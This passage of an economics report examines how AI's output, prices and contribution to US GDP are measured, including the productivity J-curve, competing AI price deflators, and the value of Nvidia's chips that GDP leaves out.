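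The next year, all 100 workers return to production, and the new procedures help them make 102 units. Measured productivity rises by about 7 percent. The two extra units are a return on the previous year's work, but statisticians didn't count that work as capital, so they record the units as higher TFP.

Across the economy, measured productivity growth understates true growth while this hidden investment is growing rapidly, and overstates it later, when the accumulated procedures and skills add to output and companies invest less in new ones. Measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J shape.

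Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden capital from stock-market valuations. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may come from its procedures and skills, but it may also come from monopoly profits or a bubble. This ambiguity is a serious weakness for a period that includes the dot-com boom.

Their adjustment raised the level of TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The effect was strongest for software. Over those 13 years, adjusted TFP grew only about 0.3 points a year faster than official TFP, which is far too little to have hidden a take-off in growth.

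*Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* also found US industry data consistent with a long lag before TFP rises in industries that use computers, and with possible losses while they reorganise. Chicago Booth reports that steam, too, was slow, taking nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity. After the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, productivity growth stayed below 1.5 percent a year for about 25 years, then doubled for a decade from 1915.

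The J-curve is of little use for forecasting, since productivity would dip in the same way if companies were wasting their money.

### What observers could have known

In 1990, an observer with good price data would have seen at least 15 years of extremely fast progress in chips, with almost no effect on the economy. Anyone who treated such progress as a sign of an imminent take-off would have been predicting one since the 1970s. Computers' small share of income explained why their effect was still modest, but it couldn't show when that would change.

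By 1996, the signs were clearer in manufacturing. Stiroh's statistical test dates a lasting change in manufacturing productivity growth to the third quarter of 1993, two years before the change in business as a whole. However, he ran the test on data up to late 2000. Even then, the evidence for business as a whole was weak, because a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine if growth hadn't changed.

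Computer prices would have been a more timely indicator. According to Jorgenson and Stiroh, they fell by 28 percent a year in 1995–98, compared with 15 percent in 1990–95, as chipmakers brought out new products more quickly. But prices had been falling rapidly for decades, so an observer in 1996 could easily have mistaken the faster decline for a temporary fluctuation.

Evidence about the industries that used computers came much later. In 2000, Jorgenson and Stiroh, who lacked detailed industry data for 1995–98, still concluded that finance and other services were lagging, and saw little sign of gains spreading to them from computer makers. Months later, Stiroh found that heavy users of computers had contributed most of the acceleration, though his industry capital data ended in 1996.

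Data revisions also changed which sectors appeared to have sped up. Gordon had estimated that computer production accounted for the entire improvement in underlying productivity growth, about 0.3 points. After a major revision of the national accounts in October 1999, and with newer data, he raised his estimate of the improvement to 0.5 points. Oliner and Sichel note that this left 0.2 points for the rest of business, which contradicted his original conclusion.

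By 2000, forecasters were at greater risk of overestimating growth than of underestimating it. American companies had invested $373 billion in information technology in 1999, more than 30 percent of all business investment. Jorgenson recalls in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* that forecasting models had been "seriously off track" since 1995 and forecasters had repeatedly raised their projections. The Congressional Budget Office expected business labour productivity to grow by 2.3 percent a year from 1999 to 2010, up from 1.9 percent in the 1990s.

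Online commerce still added very little to growth, despite the excitement about it. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10 percent. The savings came to about $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output. Spread over four years, that was well under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

There were also reasons in 2000 to doubt that a take-off had begun. Labour productivity had grown by 2.67 percent a year since 1995, slightly less than in 1947–73. Stiroh found that the two broad industries producing information technology had a flat share of the private economy, 4.4 percent before 1995 and 4.3 percent afterwards, because falling prices offset their rapid real growth. The narrower computer and chip sectors that Oliner and Sichel studied did gain share, but neither was becoming a large part of the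 economy.

The dot-com crash of 2000 ended the investment boom, but productivity grew quickly for about five more years. A crash in AI shares would therefore be poor evidence that companies had stopped benefiting from AI. Good productivity figures after a crash wouldn't show that a take-off was coming either. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh acknowledged that information technology had become less important since 2000 but still projected productivity growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade, and actual growth was much slower.

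### Will AI follow the same order?

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, expect a similar sequence for AI. Technology gets better and cheaper first, then investment and adoption follow, and finally there are measurable productivity gains. They conclude that the evidence up to mid-2026 fits the building stage. Companies still have to connect AI to their own systems, which is often costly.

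But the investment stage may look different with AI. In the 1990s, retailers and banks bought their own computers, so their equipment spending was a clue to where productivity would rise. Companies now often rent AI from a few technology firms, which own most of the data centres, so the investment appears in those firms' accounts instead of their customers'. Each industry's spending on AI services would be a better clue than its stock of computers.

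Prices may also be less useful as an early indicator this time. Computer prices fell faster as the 1990s boom began, but the official US price index for business computers has recently risen. Soto and colleagues show that AI chips have become much cheaper for the performance they offer, but warn that memory is becoming a bottleneck. Scarcity could therefore hide a price signal like the one available in 1996.

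The lag between investment and productivity could be shorter if AI can do some of the reorganising itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. AI may also speed up AI research before it affects most other industries, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. The computers of the 1990s mostly made workers more productive, and nearly every industry still needed people to operate them. If AI and robots replaced those people, machinery and metals could lead, as in Binder's model, and the computer boom would be a poor guide to the order in which sectors speed up.

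## How can the price and output of AI services be measured?

Economists can estimate roughly how much buyers spend on AI, but their estimates of how fast its price is falling range from about 25 percent a year to well over 90 percent. Depending on which estimate a statistician uses as a deflator, the real output of AI services in 2024 either roughly tripled or grew 40-fold or more.

### What buyers pay for

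Consumers usually use AI for free or pay a monthly subscription. Businesses can also connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of token. Prompt tokens are the text a customer sends, completion tokens are the text the model writes back, and reasoning tokens are its intermediate working. Cache tokens are repeated text that the provider has already processed and bills at a heavy discount. The median model costs three times as much per completion token as per prompt token.

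Some companies have begun to charge for finished work. Salesforce charges a fixed rate for each conversation its Agentforce software completes, according to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026).

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of finished work. Suppose an old model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt at a task and succeeds a quarter of the time. Each attempt costs 20 cents, so each success costs 80 cents. A new model costs $6 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds three quarters of the time. Each attempt costs 30 cents, so each success costs 40 cents, half as much as with the old model even though the price per token has tripled.

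If a person also has to check each attempt, at $3 per check, a success costs $12.80 with the old model and $4.40 with the new one. Almost all of this saving comes from fewer failures, and cheaper tokens would save little.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell by about two thirds, even though the price per token nearly tripled.

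Average prices can be equally misleading because they don't account for changes in quality. Demirer and colleagues found that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid about $1 per million prompt tokens throughout 2025. But the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that combines eight benchmarks.

A matched-model index would miss most of this improvement because closed models, which only their developers can license, usually keep their launch price while they are on sale. Their successors often cost the same. The index would also miss improvements to assistants sold for a fixed monthly fee.

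### How Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI output

Korinek and McKelvey have made the most complete attempt to measure the output of the US AI sector. They start with electricity use because AI companies publish little about their sales and costs. They calculate how many hours the chips ran from estimates of AI data centres' power use, the mix of chips, and each chip's power rating. They then multiply those hours by the rental price of each type of chip.

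Suppose a data centre uses 10 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The chips have then run for a total of about 7.1 million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, that computing is worth about $14 million.

By this method, US spending on AI computing grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, about 144 percent a year. Physical computing power grew faster, by about 213 percent a year, because newer chips do more for each dollar of rent. Korinek and McKelvey checked these results against a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales and found the two broadly consistent, after allowing for the second estimate's wider coverage.

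They then assume that half the computing goes to running models for users, known as inference, and half to research and training.

For inference, they use OpenRouter prices that Demirer and his co-authors collected. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and record the lowest prompt price in each tier. They then chain the average month-to-month price changes into an index. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so an expensive new model doesn't register as a price rise.

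On this measure, the price of a token at a given level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as the year before. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), which means the price per answer fell by about 94 percent a year.

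Training, like most in-house research, has no market price, so Korinek and McKelvey instead use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two thirds a year.

| Step | Multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 2.45 |
| Tokens per dollar, allowing for longer answers (35 ÷ 2.2) | 15.9 |
| **Inference output (2.45 × 15.9)** | **39** |
| Physical computing power | 3.12 |
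| Training results per unit of computing | 2.83 |
| **Training output (3.12 × 2.83)** | **8.8** |
| **Total output (average of 39 and 8.8)** | **23.9** |

A 23.9-fold rise is growth of 2,290 percent. Spending accounts for only a factor of 2.45, and the deflators account for the rest.

The result also depends on how the two kinds of output are averaged. Korinek and McKelvey weight them by their shares of spending, which gives a growth factor of 23.9. The chain-weighting formula that US statisticians use for GDP would give a factor of about 18.5 from the same two numbers, or growth of about 1,750 percent.

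### AI as an island economy

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP, which treats all data centres and AI laboratories as an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity, labour and chips, and exports AI services. Its GDP, like any country's, is the value of its final products minus the inputs it buys from elsewhere.

The 2025 estimate counts $110 billion of training as investment in new models. It values AI services at $164 billion, 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, because the companies also earn a return on their models and software. It then subtracts $12 billion for power, $11 billion for the labour that builds and runs the services, and $0.4 billion for data-centre staff from the $274 billion total. The result is about $250 billion, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines. New chips and buildings don't change this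 figure, because the island's investment in them is offset by the cost of importing them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP at current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

The second row implies growth of about 2,600 percent a year. The last figure, which is about as large as the whole US economy, is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. Nobody would have bought nearly that much at those prices. In trade terms, the island exports far more every year but gets far less for each unit.

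AI's effect on US GDP is hard to estimate because most AI output is an intermediate input. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the quality gains passed straight into final output. Under that assumption, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't believe this happened, and say that AI is not yet distorting the headline figures much.

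The upper bound also depends on the index formula. AI computing was about 0.3 percent of US GDP in 2024, so growth of 2,271 percent adds about 7 percentage points to GDP growth when 2024 prices are the weights. With 2025 prices as the weights, it adds only about 0.7 points, because the price of AI output fell by more than 90 percent in a year. Chain weighting averages the two growth rates and gives about 3.8 points, close to the published figure.

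### Other estimates of AI prices

Several studies have found that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen steeply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell at rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4.

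Epoch AI has since called these figures less than ideal evidence, because they leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks or trained them on the questions. Its newer and very rough estimate is that the full cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, software that an AI system could first build for $50,000 would cost $500 to build two years later.

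The rate at which the cost of a correct answer falls varies just as much with the test. A study cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set. The estimate also depends on the type of trend line. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits three types to the same coding results and gets halving times from 1.0 to 2.4 months, equivalent to price falls of about 3,000-fold and 30-fold a year.

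Bontadini and colleagues find a much slower decline because they track the launch prices of leading models. They averaged prompt and completion token prices for 19 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Prices fell on trend by 24.5 percent a year, or by 38.5 percent after they divided each price by the model's score on an index of AI capabilities. In *Our AI work*, a summary of the project, co-author Haskel (2026) puts the quality-adjusted fall at 30 percent. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or falls of 47 and 36 percent a year.

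The table applies some of these rates to the same 2.45-fold rise in spending. The rates cover somewhat different periods, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Estimate | What it follows | Price fall per year | Inference output in 2024, if 1 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch prices of leading models | 24.5% | 3.2 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted | The same, divided by ability score | 38.5% | 4.0 |
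| Epoch AI, 2026 | Full cost of reaching a given ability | 80–90% | 12–25 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, allowing for longer answers | 94% | 39 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | 97% | 77 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model with a given score | 89–99.9% | 22–2,200 |

Much of the gap comes from how each method treats new low-priced models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model at about 3 percent of GPT-4's original price. Bontadini and colleagues excluded R1 from their trend because they regard its price as a deliberate attempt to break into the market. In an index that tracks the cheapest model in each tier, a model like R1 can set the tier's price.

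The slower estimate divides price by a score on the capabilities index, which makes sense only if a model with twice the score is worth twice as much. The index has no natural zero, and its makers set the scale by giving one model about 130 points and another 150. Adding 100 points to every score would not change the ranking of models, but it would shrink the quality adjustment. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this problem by comparing prices only within a tier. The slower estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted trend runs from a 14 percent to a 56 percent fall per year.

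### Are the best models getting cheaper?

By the first half of 2026, the best models were probably getting more expensive per token. In Bontadini and colleagues' data, GPT-4 launched at $45 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at $5 in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then launched at $15 in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro at $21 a month later. Part of the rise comes from comparing an ordinary model with premium ones, but Tunguz (2026) also found in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that flagship models' prices fell and then rose, and that budget models had become more expensive again.

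The price of older AI abilities can collapse even as the best models become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen very rapidly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. A company can now buy GPT-4's abilities for almost nothing, but it may pay more than it did a year ago if it always wants the best model.

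A good deflator would weight customers who use frontier models and customers who use less capable ones by what they spend. Most use is of models some way below the frontier. In December 2025, nine tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers chose the most capable models on average, and people translating text chose some of the least capable.

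### How far to trust the index

The most serious doubt about Korinek and McKelvey's index is whether two models in the same tier are equivalent. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores. Yet open models supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Customers may distrust open models for reasons unrelated to quality, or closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

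Suppose everyone uses a $10 model, and a $1 model with the same benchmark score comes out. An index of the lowest price falls by 90 percent. If three quarters of customers stay with the $10 model, the average price falls by only 22.5 percent. If they stay because the $10 model does better work, the smaller figure is closer to the true fall in price.

The allowance for longer answers is also crude. The 2.2-fold annual increase is an average across models that were improving, but newer models may need fewer tokens at a fixed level of ability, as in the FrontierMath example. In that case, the true price fell by more than 94 percent. Like other price indexes, this one leaves out the benefit of entirely new abilities, so it understates the fall.

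As with computer chips, even an accurate deflator wouldn't show how much users benefit. For example, a lawyer who needs one contract reviewed gains little from being able to afford 16 reviews.

The assumption that spending is split evenly between inference and training is based on anecdotes, but it affects estimated growth less than the deflator does. Total output in 2024 would have grown 30-fold if 70 percent of spending went to inference, and 18-fold if 30 percent did.

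Profit margins could cause larger errors. Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing, but take their deflator from the prices that customers pay. If sellers halved their prices by accepting lower margins, estimated spending wouldn't change but the deflator would halve, so measured output would double with no increase in actual output. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which they consider consistent with stable margins, though they admit that they know little about margins.

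Measured inference output may overstate real growth. It grew 39-fold in 2024 while computing power grew 3.1-fold, which implies that each unit of computing produced about 12.5 times as much. For training, the corresponding gain was less than 3-fold. The two gains needn't match, since developers can train small models to imitate large ones, and small models are much cheaper to run. But falling margins, or cheap models that do better on benchmarks than in practice, would also widen the gap. The published version of Demirer's study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, lists competition as one of three causes of the price collapse, alongside more efficient models and better hardware.

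Korinek and McKelvey rightly argue that growth would still be extraordinary if their adjustments were somewhat too large, since spending more than doubled each year even without any quality adjustment. But growth of 145 percent and growth of 2,290 percent have very different implications for a sector this small, so their index is better evidence that AI output is growing than of how fast it is growing.

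### When AI prices stop falling

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the fall in AI prices could slow or reverse once AI can do much of the work that people do. Sellers of AI now compete mainly with each other and with older models. If AI could replace workers in general, buyers would compare its price with wages. Growth in AI output would then contribute much more directly to GDP.

Suppose AI can do an hour of an accountant's work with $1 of computing, and an accountant costs $40 an hour. Firms would be willing to pay up to $40, but competing sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to $1. The price would rise only if a few sellers controlled the market or there weren't enough chips to meet demand. In a chip shortage, firms would bid against each other for the available computing, though the price could fall again as companies built more data centres.

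Fast growth in the AI sector would matter much more if prices stopped falling. AI GDP was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025. If it kept growing by 144 percent a year with no further fall in price, it would reach 2 percent of the economy's 2025 size after one year, 5 percent after two and 12 percent after three. It would directly add around 7 percentage points to growth in the third year, before allowing for any work it displaced elsewhere. Growth might not continue at this rate from a larger base, but the end of falling prices could still be an important signal.

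Past evidence doesn't suggest that this is close. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider of a model cuts its price by 1 percent, use of its service rises by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. Some of that increase comes from customers switching from other providers, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less. Using data from 1998 to 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that as computers and software became cheaper, firms used more of them in place of other inputs, but not enough to raise the share of costs spent on them. In their simulation, a 10 percent annual fall in these prices raises labour's share of income. They warn that AI could change this pattern by taking over tasks that used to require human judgement.

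Prices could also stop falling for reasons that have nothing to do with replacing workers:

- **Scarce inputs.** Soto and colleagues note that memory costs feed into what firms pay for AI, and a shortage of chips or power would do the same.
- **The end of cheap introductory prices.** Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets current pricing as a sign that sellers put adoption ahead of short-term profit. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that leading AI firms can't recover their rising costs and are sliding into a price war. If some of them failed, the survivors could charge more.
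- **Slower technical progress.** Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them. That would limit how cheap a given ability can become.

The higher flagship prices of 2026 fit any of these explanations. Rents for AI chips wouldn't show which is right, because they would rise both in an ordinary shortage and if firms were bidding for computing to replace staff. Buyers' behaviour would be more informative. If companies paid more for AI while using more of it, and spent less on wages for the same output, they would probably be replacing labour. Stevens (2026) notes in *Payrolls to Prompts* that there is still little evidence on whether firms are doing this. Public price data are also limited. Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a series of token prices, because large customers negotiate private contracts and may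 not pay the listed rates.

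## How much of the AI boom does GDP leave out?

Official GDP figures probably leave out a few tenths of a percentage point of US growth a year. The largest known omission is most of the chip designer Nvidia's earnings on chips made and sold abroad, which Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) puts at about 0.3 points. AI-related spending added an average of about 0.6 points to measured annual growth between early 2025 and early 2026, so the omission matters a good deal for judging the boom, but it is far too small to hide a take-off in economic growth.

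### How AI spending enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending on final products by households, businesses and governments, then adding exports and subtracting imports. A new data centre counts as investment, and a ChatGPT subscription for personal use counts as consumption. Computing that a foreign company rents from an American data centre counts as an export. But the AI subscriptions that businesses buy for their staff are intermediate inputs, so statisticians don't count them separately.

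GDP includes the value of AI that businesses use to make other products, but that value is hard to see. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software company. If the tool makes programmers more productive, the gain should appear in the software company's profits, where statisticians can't separate it from other influences.

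Nobody has good data on how much AI output goes to final buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) assume the share is large, because few ordinary businesses use AI heavily yet. Korinek and McKelvey think most AI output is an intermediate input. If the share going to final buyers is large, AI services could soon add a lot to GDP directly. Carpinelli and her co-authors calculate that a rack of Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully rented rack would pay for itself in under nine months, although these are list prices and large customers negotiate their own.

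Statisticians count research and development as investment, so training a new AI model should add to GDP before the model earns anything. Whether it does depends partly on how companies fill in National Science Foundation surveys, the main source for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates of research spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training, all of it on American computing and staff. GDP rises by $100 million if the company reports the spending as research, but if it reports ordinary running costs, GDP doesn't rise until customers start paying for the model.

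The bureau's staff regard the research and software behind AI as assets, but not AI itself. According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, does make AI a distinct asset. A separate entry would make AI investment easier to track, but it wouldn't raise GDP where statisticians already count the spending as software or research.

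GDP can also overstate the gains from an investment boom, because it counts new servers in full without subtracting the value lost on the old ones they replace. Because AI servers become obsolete quickly, Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income, which subtracts this loss, than to gross income.

### What is left after imports

Imported servers add nothing to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports from spending. The subtraction only removes foreign products already counted in investment and consumption, so it doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer.

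The correction is large for AI. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) reports that these products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Their value grew 73 percent from 2023 to 2025, while the value of all other imports grew 3 percent.

Federal Reserve staff economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate what remains after this subtraction. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of annualised GDP growth.

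| Quarter | Software | Computers | Data centres and power | Net imports of computers and parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

In the first quarter of 2026, these components added 0.73 points to growth, after net imports subtracted 0.45 points. That was about a third of the 2.1 percent growth rate reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. In the previous quarter, imports offset most of the investment's contribution, leaving only 0.14 points. Computer purchases contributed almost the same amount in both quarters, and most of the increase came from software.

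Software is also the least certain part of the estimate, because the category includes payroll programs as well as AI models. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Yet software supplies more than three fifths of the total over the five quarters, and without it the average contribution falls from 0.56 points to 0.21.

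The estimate may also subtract too little for imports. Trade figures don't show whether businesses or households buy imported computers, so Soto and his co-authors subtract only a fraction of them. The fraction is the share of capital goods in a broader group of imports that also includes consumer goods. If that group contained $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, they would subtract 60 percent of computer imports. Servers go almost entirely to businesses, so the true fraction is probably higher. Computer hardware also makes up only about half of AI-related imports, and the estimate doesn't subtract imported cooling or electrical equipment.

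Carpinelli and her co-authors, who use somewhat different categories and another method of removing imports, estimate a net contribution of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with the Federal Reserve economists' estimates of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.4. Both sets of estimates peak in the second quarter, but they differ too much to rely on the figure for any single quarter.

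### The missing value of Nvidia's chips

Both estimates take the import figures as given. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but foreign contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them. Nvidia then sells the chips to server makers abroad, who sell finished servers to American data centres.

Epoch AI uses invented prices to illustrate the problem. Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. Foreign companies have added $20,000 of value and Nvidia has added $30,000, so US GDP should rise by $30,000.

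| | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Contribution to GDP** | **+$30,000** | **$0** |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so statisticians subtract it along with the foreign companies' share. That would be correct if they also counted Nvidia's work as an export, but they don't, because US goods export figures come from customs records and the chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker. The BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that customs documents don't cover such sales and that it has no other source of data on them.

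Nvidia's earnings don't show up among other exports either. They would count as exports of intellectual property if TSMC paid for the right to use Nvidia's designs, but Nvidia pays TSMC. Another category, merchanting, covers goods that a US company buys and resells abroad unchanged. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because contractors test and package them between purchase and resale.

The same amount is missing from US GDP if the chip ends up in a French data centre. The United States then records neither the investment nor the import, but it still omits the $30,000 export. Taiwan correctly leaves the money out too, because it counts only what its own companies earn. Nvidia's $30,000 is therefore missing from gross world product, the measure researchers use to define explosive growth.

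Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone, the import price covers roughly what it paid the factory, and the rest of the American retail price stays in GDP. When it sells a phone overseas, it usually sells through a foreign subsidiary, which sends the markup home as a recorded payment for intellectual property. Epoch AI had an AI agent check 414 US industries for similar gaps, and the agent attributed about $140 billion to semiconductors and $4 billion to everything else. The check was rough, but it suggests the problem is concentrated in chips.

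Carpinelli and her co-authors had warned in January 2026 that official figures might miss such income. Epoch AI estimated its size using the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in. The estimate could be too high, because some chips may enter the country at cost, or too low, because it leaves out what Nvidia spends domestically on coordinating production. GDP counts the cost of designing the chips as research investment but omits the income that the designs later bring in.

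As a result, measured GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. In a $31 trillion economy, that corresponds to a rise of roughly $90 billion in Nvidia's yearly US profits. If those profits stayed at today's level, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be right. Adding 0.3 points to the Federal Reserve economists' average of 0.56 would increase AI's estimated contribution to growth by about half.

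Epoch AI calculates that measured GDP growth could be almost 2 percentage points too low by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. In a $35 trillion economy, a gap of 1.8 points would require Nvidia's annual profits to rise by about $620 billion in one year. The extrapolation also assumes that Nvidia keeps making and selling its chips abroad and that accounting rules don't change. A fall in AI investment or stronger competition would be enough to prevent such a gap. But if chip profits did grow that fast, the increase would appear in Nvidia's quarterly accounts and not in GDP.

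Under the International Monetary Fund's 2025 guidelines, countries should count such sales as exports of goods. The BEA considered a similar rule in 2014 but made no plans to adopt it, partly because the data were hard to collect. Critics also objected that counting foreign-made goods as US exports would undermine efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Epoch AI suggests treating the markup as an export of intellectual property instead, which would avoid that objection but depart from the international standard. The BEA took five years to implement the last major revision of the United Nations guidelines.

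### Measuring income instead of spending

Statisticians can also calculate a country's output by adding up the wages, profits and taxes that production generates. This total, gross domestic income (GDI), should in principle equal GDP, because every dollar spent on American output becomes someone's income. GDI includes the Nvidia value missing from GDP, since Nvidia's profits and its employees' pay are American income however customs officials record the chips.

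If this were the only difference between the two measures, GDI would have grown about 0.3 points faster than GDP over the past year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that GDI grew 2.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.4 percent in the third, each time only 0.1 points faster than GDP. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because both measures contain other errors that could easily be larger than this gap. For example, GDI was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, even though GDI included Nvidia's profits.

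Many people understate their income on their tax returns, and the bureau can correct for this only approximately. Good income data also arrive later than spending data, so early estimates of GDI change more. The bureau converts GDI to real terms with the GDP deflator, so GDI can't correct errors in measuring quality. The bureau also publishes an average of GDP and GDI, which would contain about half of Nvidia's missing value.

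Goldman Sachs economists made another estimate of what GDP omits, reported in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025). They started with companies' revenue and removed price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. They found that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion. The difference is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The economists attributed it to the treatment of chips as intermediate inputs, but that explains a delay better than a lasting gap, since a chip's value should enter GDP when someone buys the finished product.

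### The older debate about missing growth

Economists had a similar argument in the 2010s, when US productivity growth slowed despite smartphones, search engines and social media. Some suspected that growth had continued and the statistics had missed it.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement error explained the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. They found that official figures understated progress in computers and communications equipment. But the error had reduced measured productivity growth more between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards, because the United States later made less of this equipment itself. Correcting the figures therefore made the slowdown look slightly worse.

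In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that US output would have been about $3 trillion a year higher by 2015 if productivity growth hadn't slowed. Even the largest estimate he found of the internet's unmeasured benefits was less than a third of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no greater in those that made or used more information technology.

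*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, seems at first to contradict this. When a better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians often impute the price change from products that survived. This can miss the improvement when a new restaurant replaces a worse one at the same price. Aghion and his co-authors used the market shares of surviving businesses to estimate that this had hidden about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013.

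However, most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants, and it didn't increase much after 2005. Aghion and his co-authors agree that it can't explain the slowdown. If statisticians miss half a point of growth every year, measured output falls further below actual output, but they can still see a change in the growth rate, and an acceleration would be hidden only if the error were growing.

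The amount of AI output that GDP leaves out may well be growing. Nvidia's profits have risen quickly, and so has the quality of AI services, which price indexes capture poorly. Studies of GDP measurement from the 2010s are a good reason to doubt that unmeasured growth is enormous, but they can't show that errors will stay small if AI becomes a much larger part of the economy.

### Free services and GDP-B

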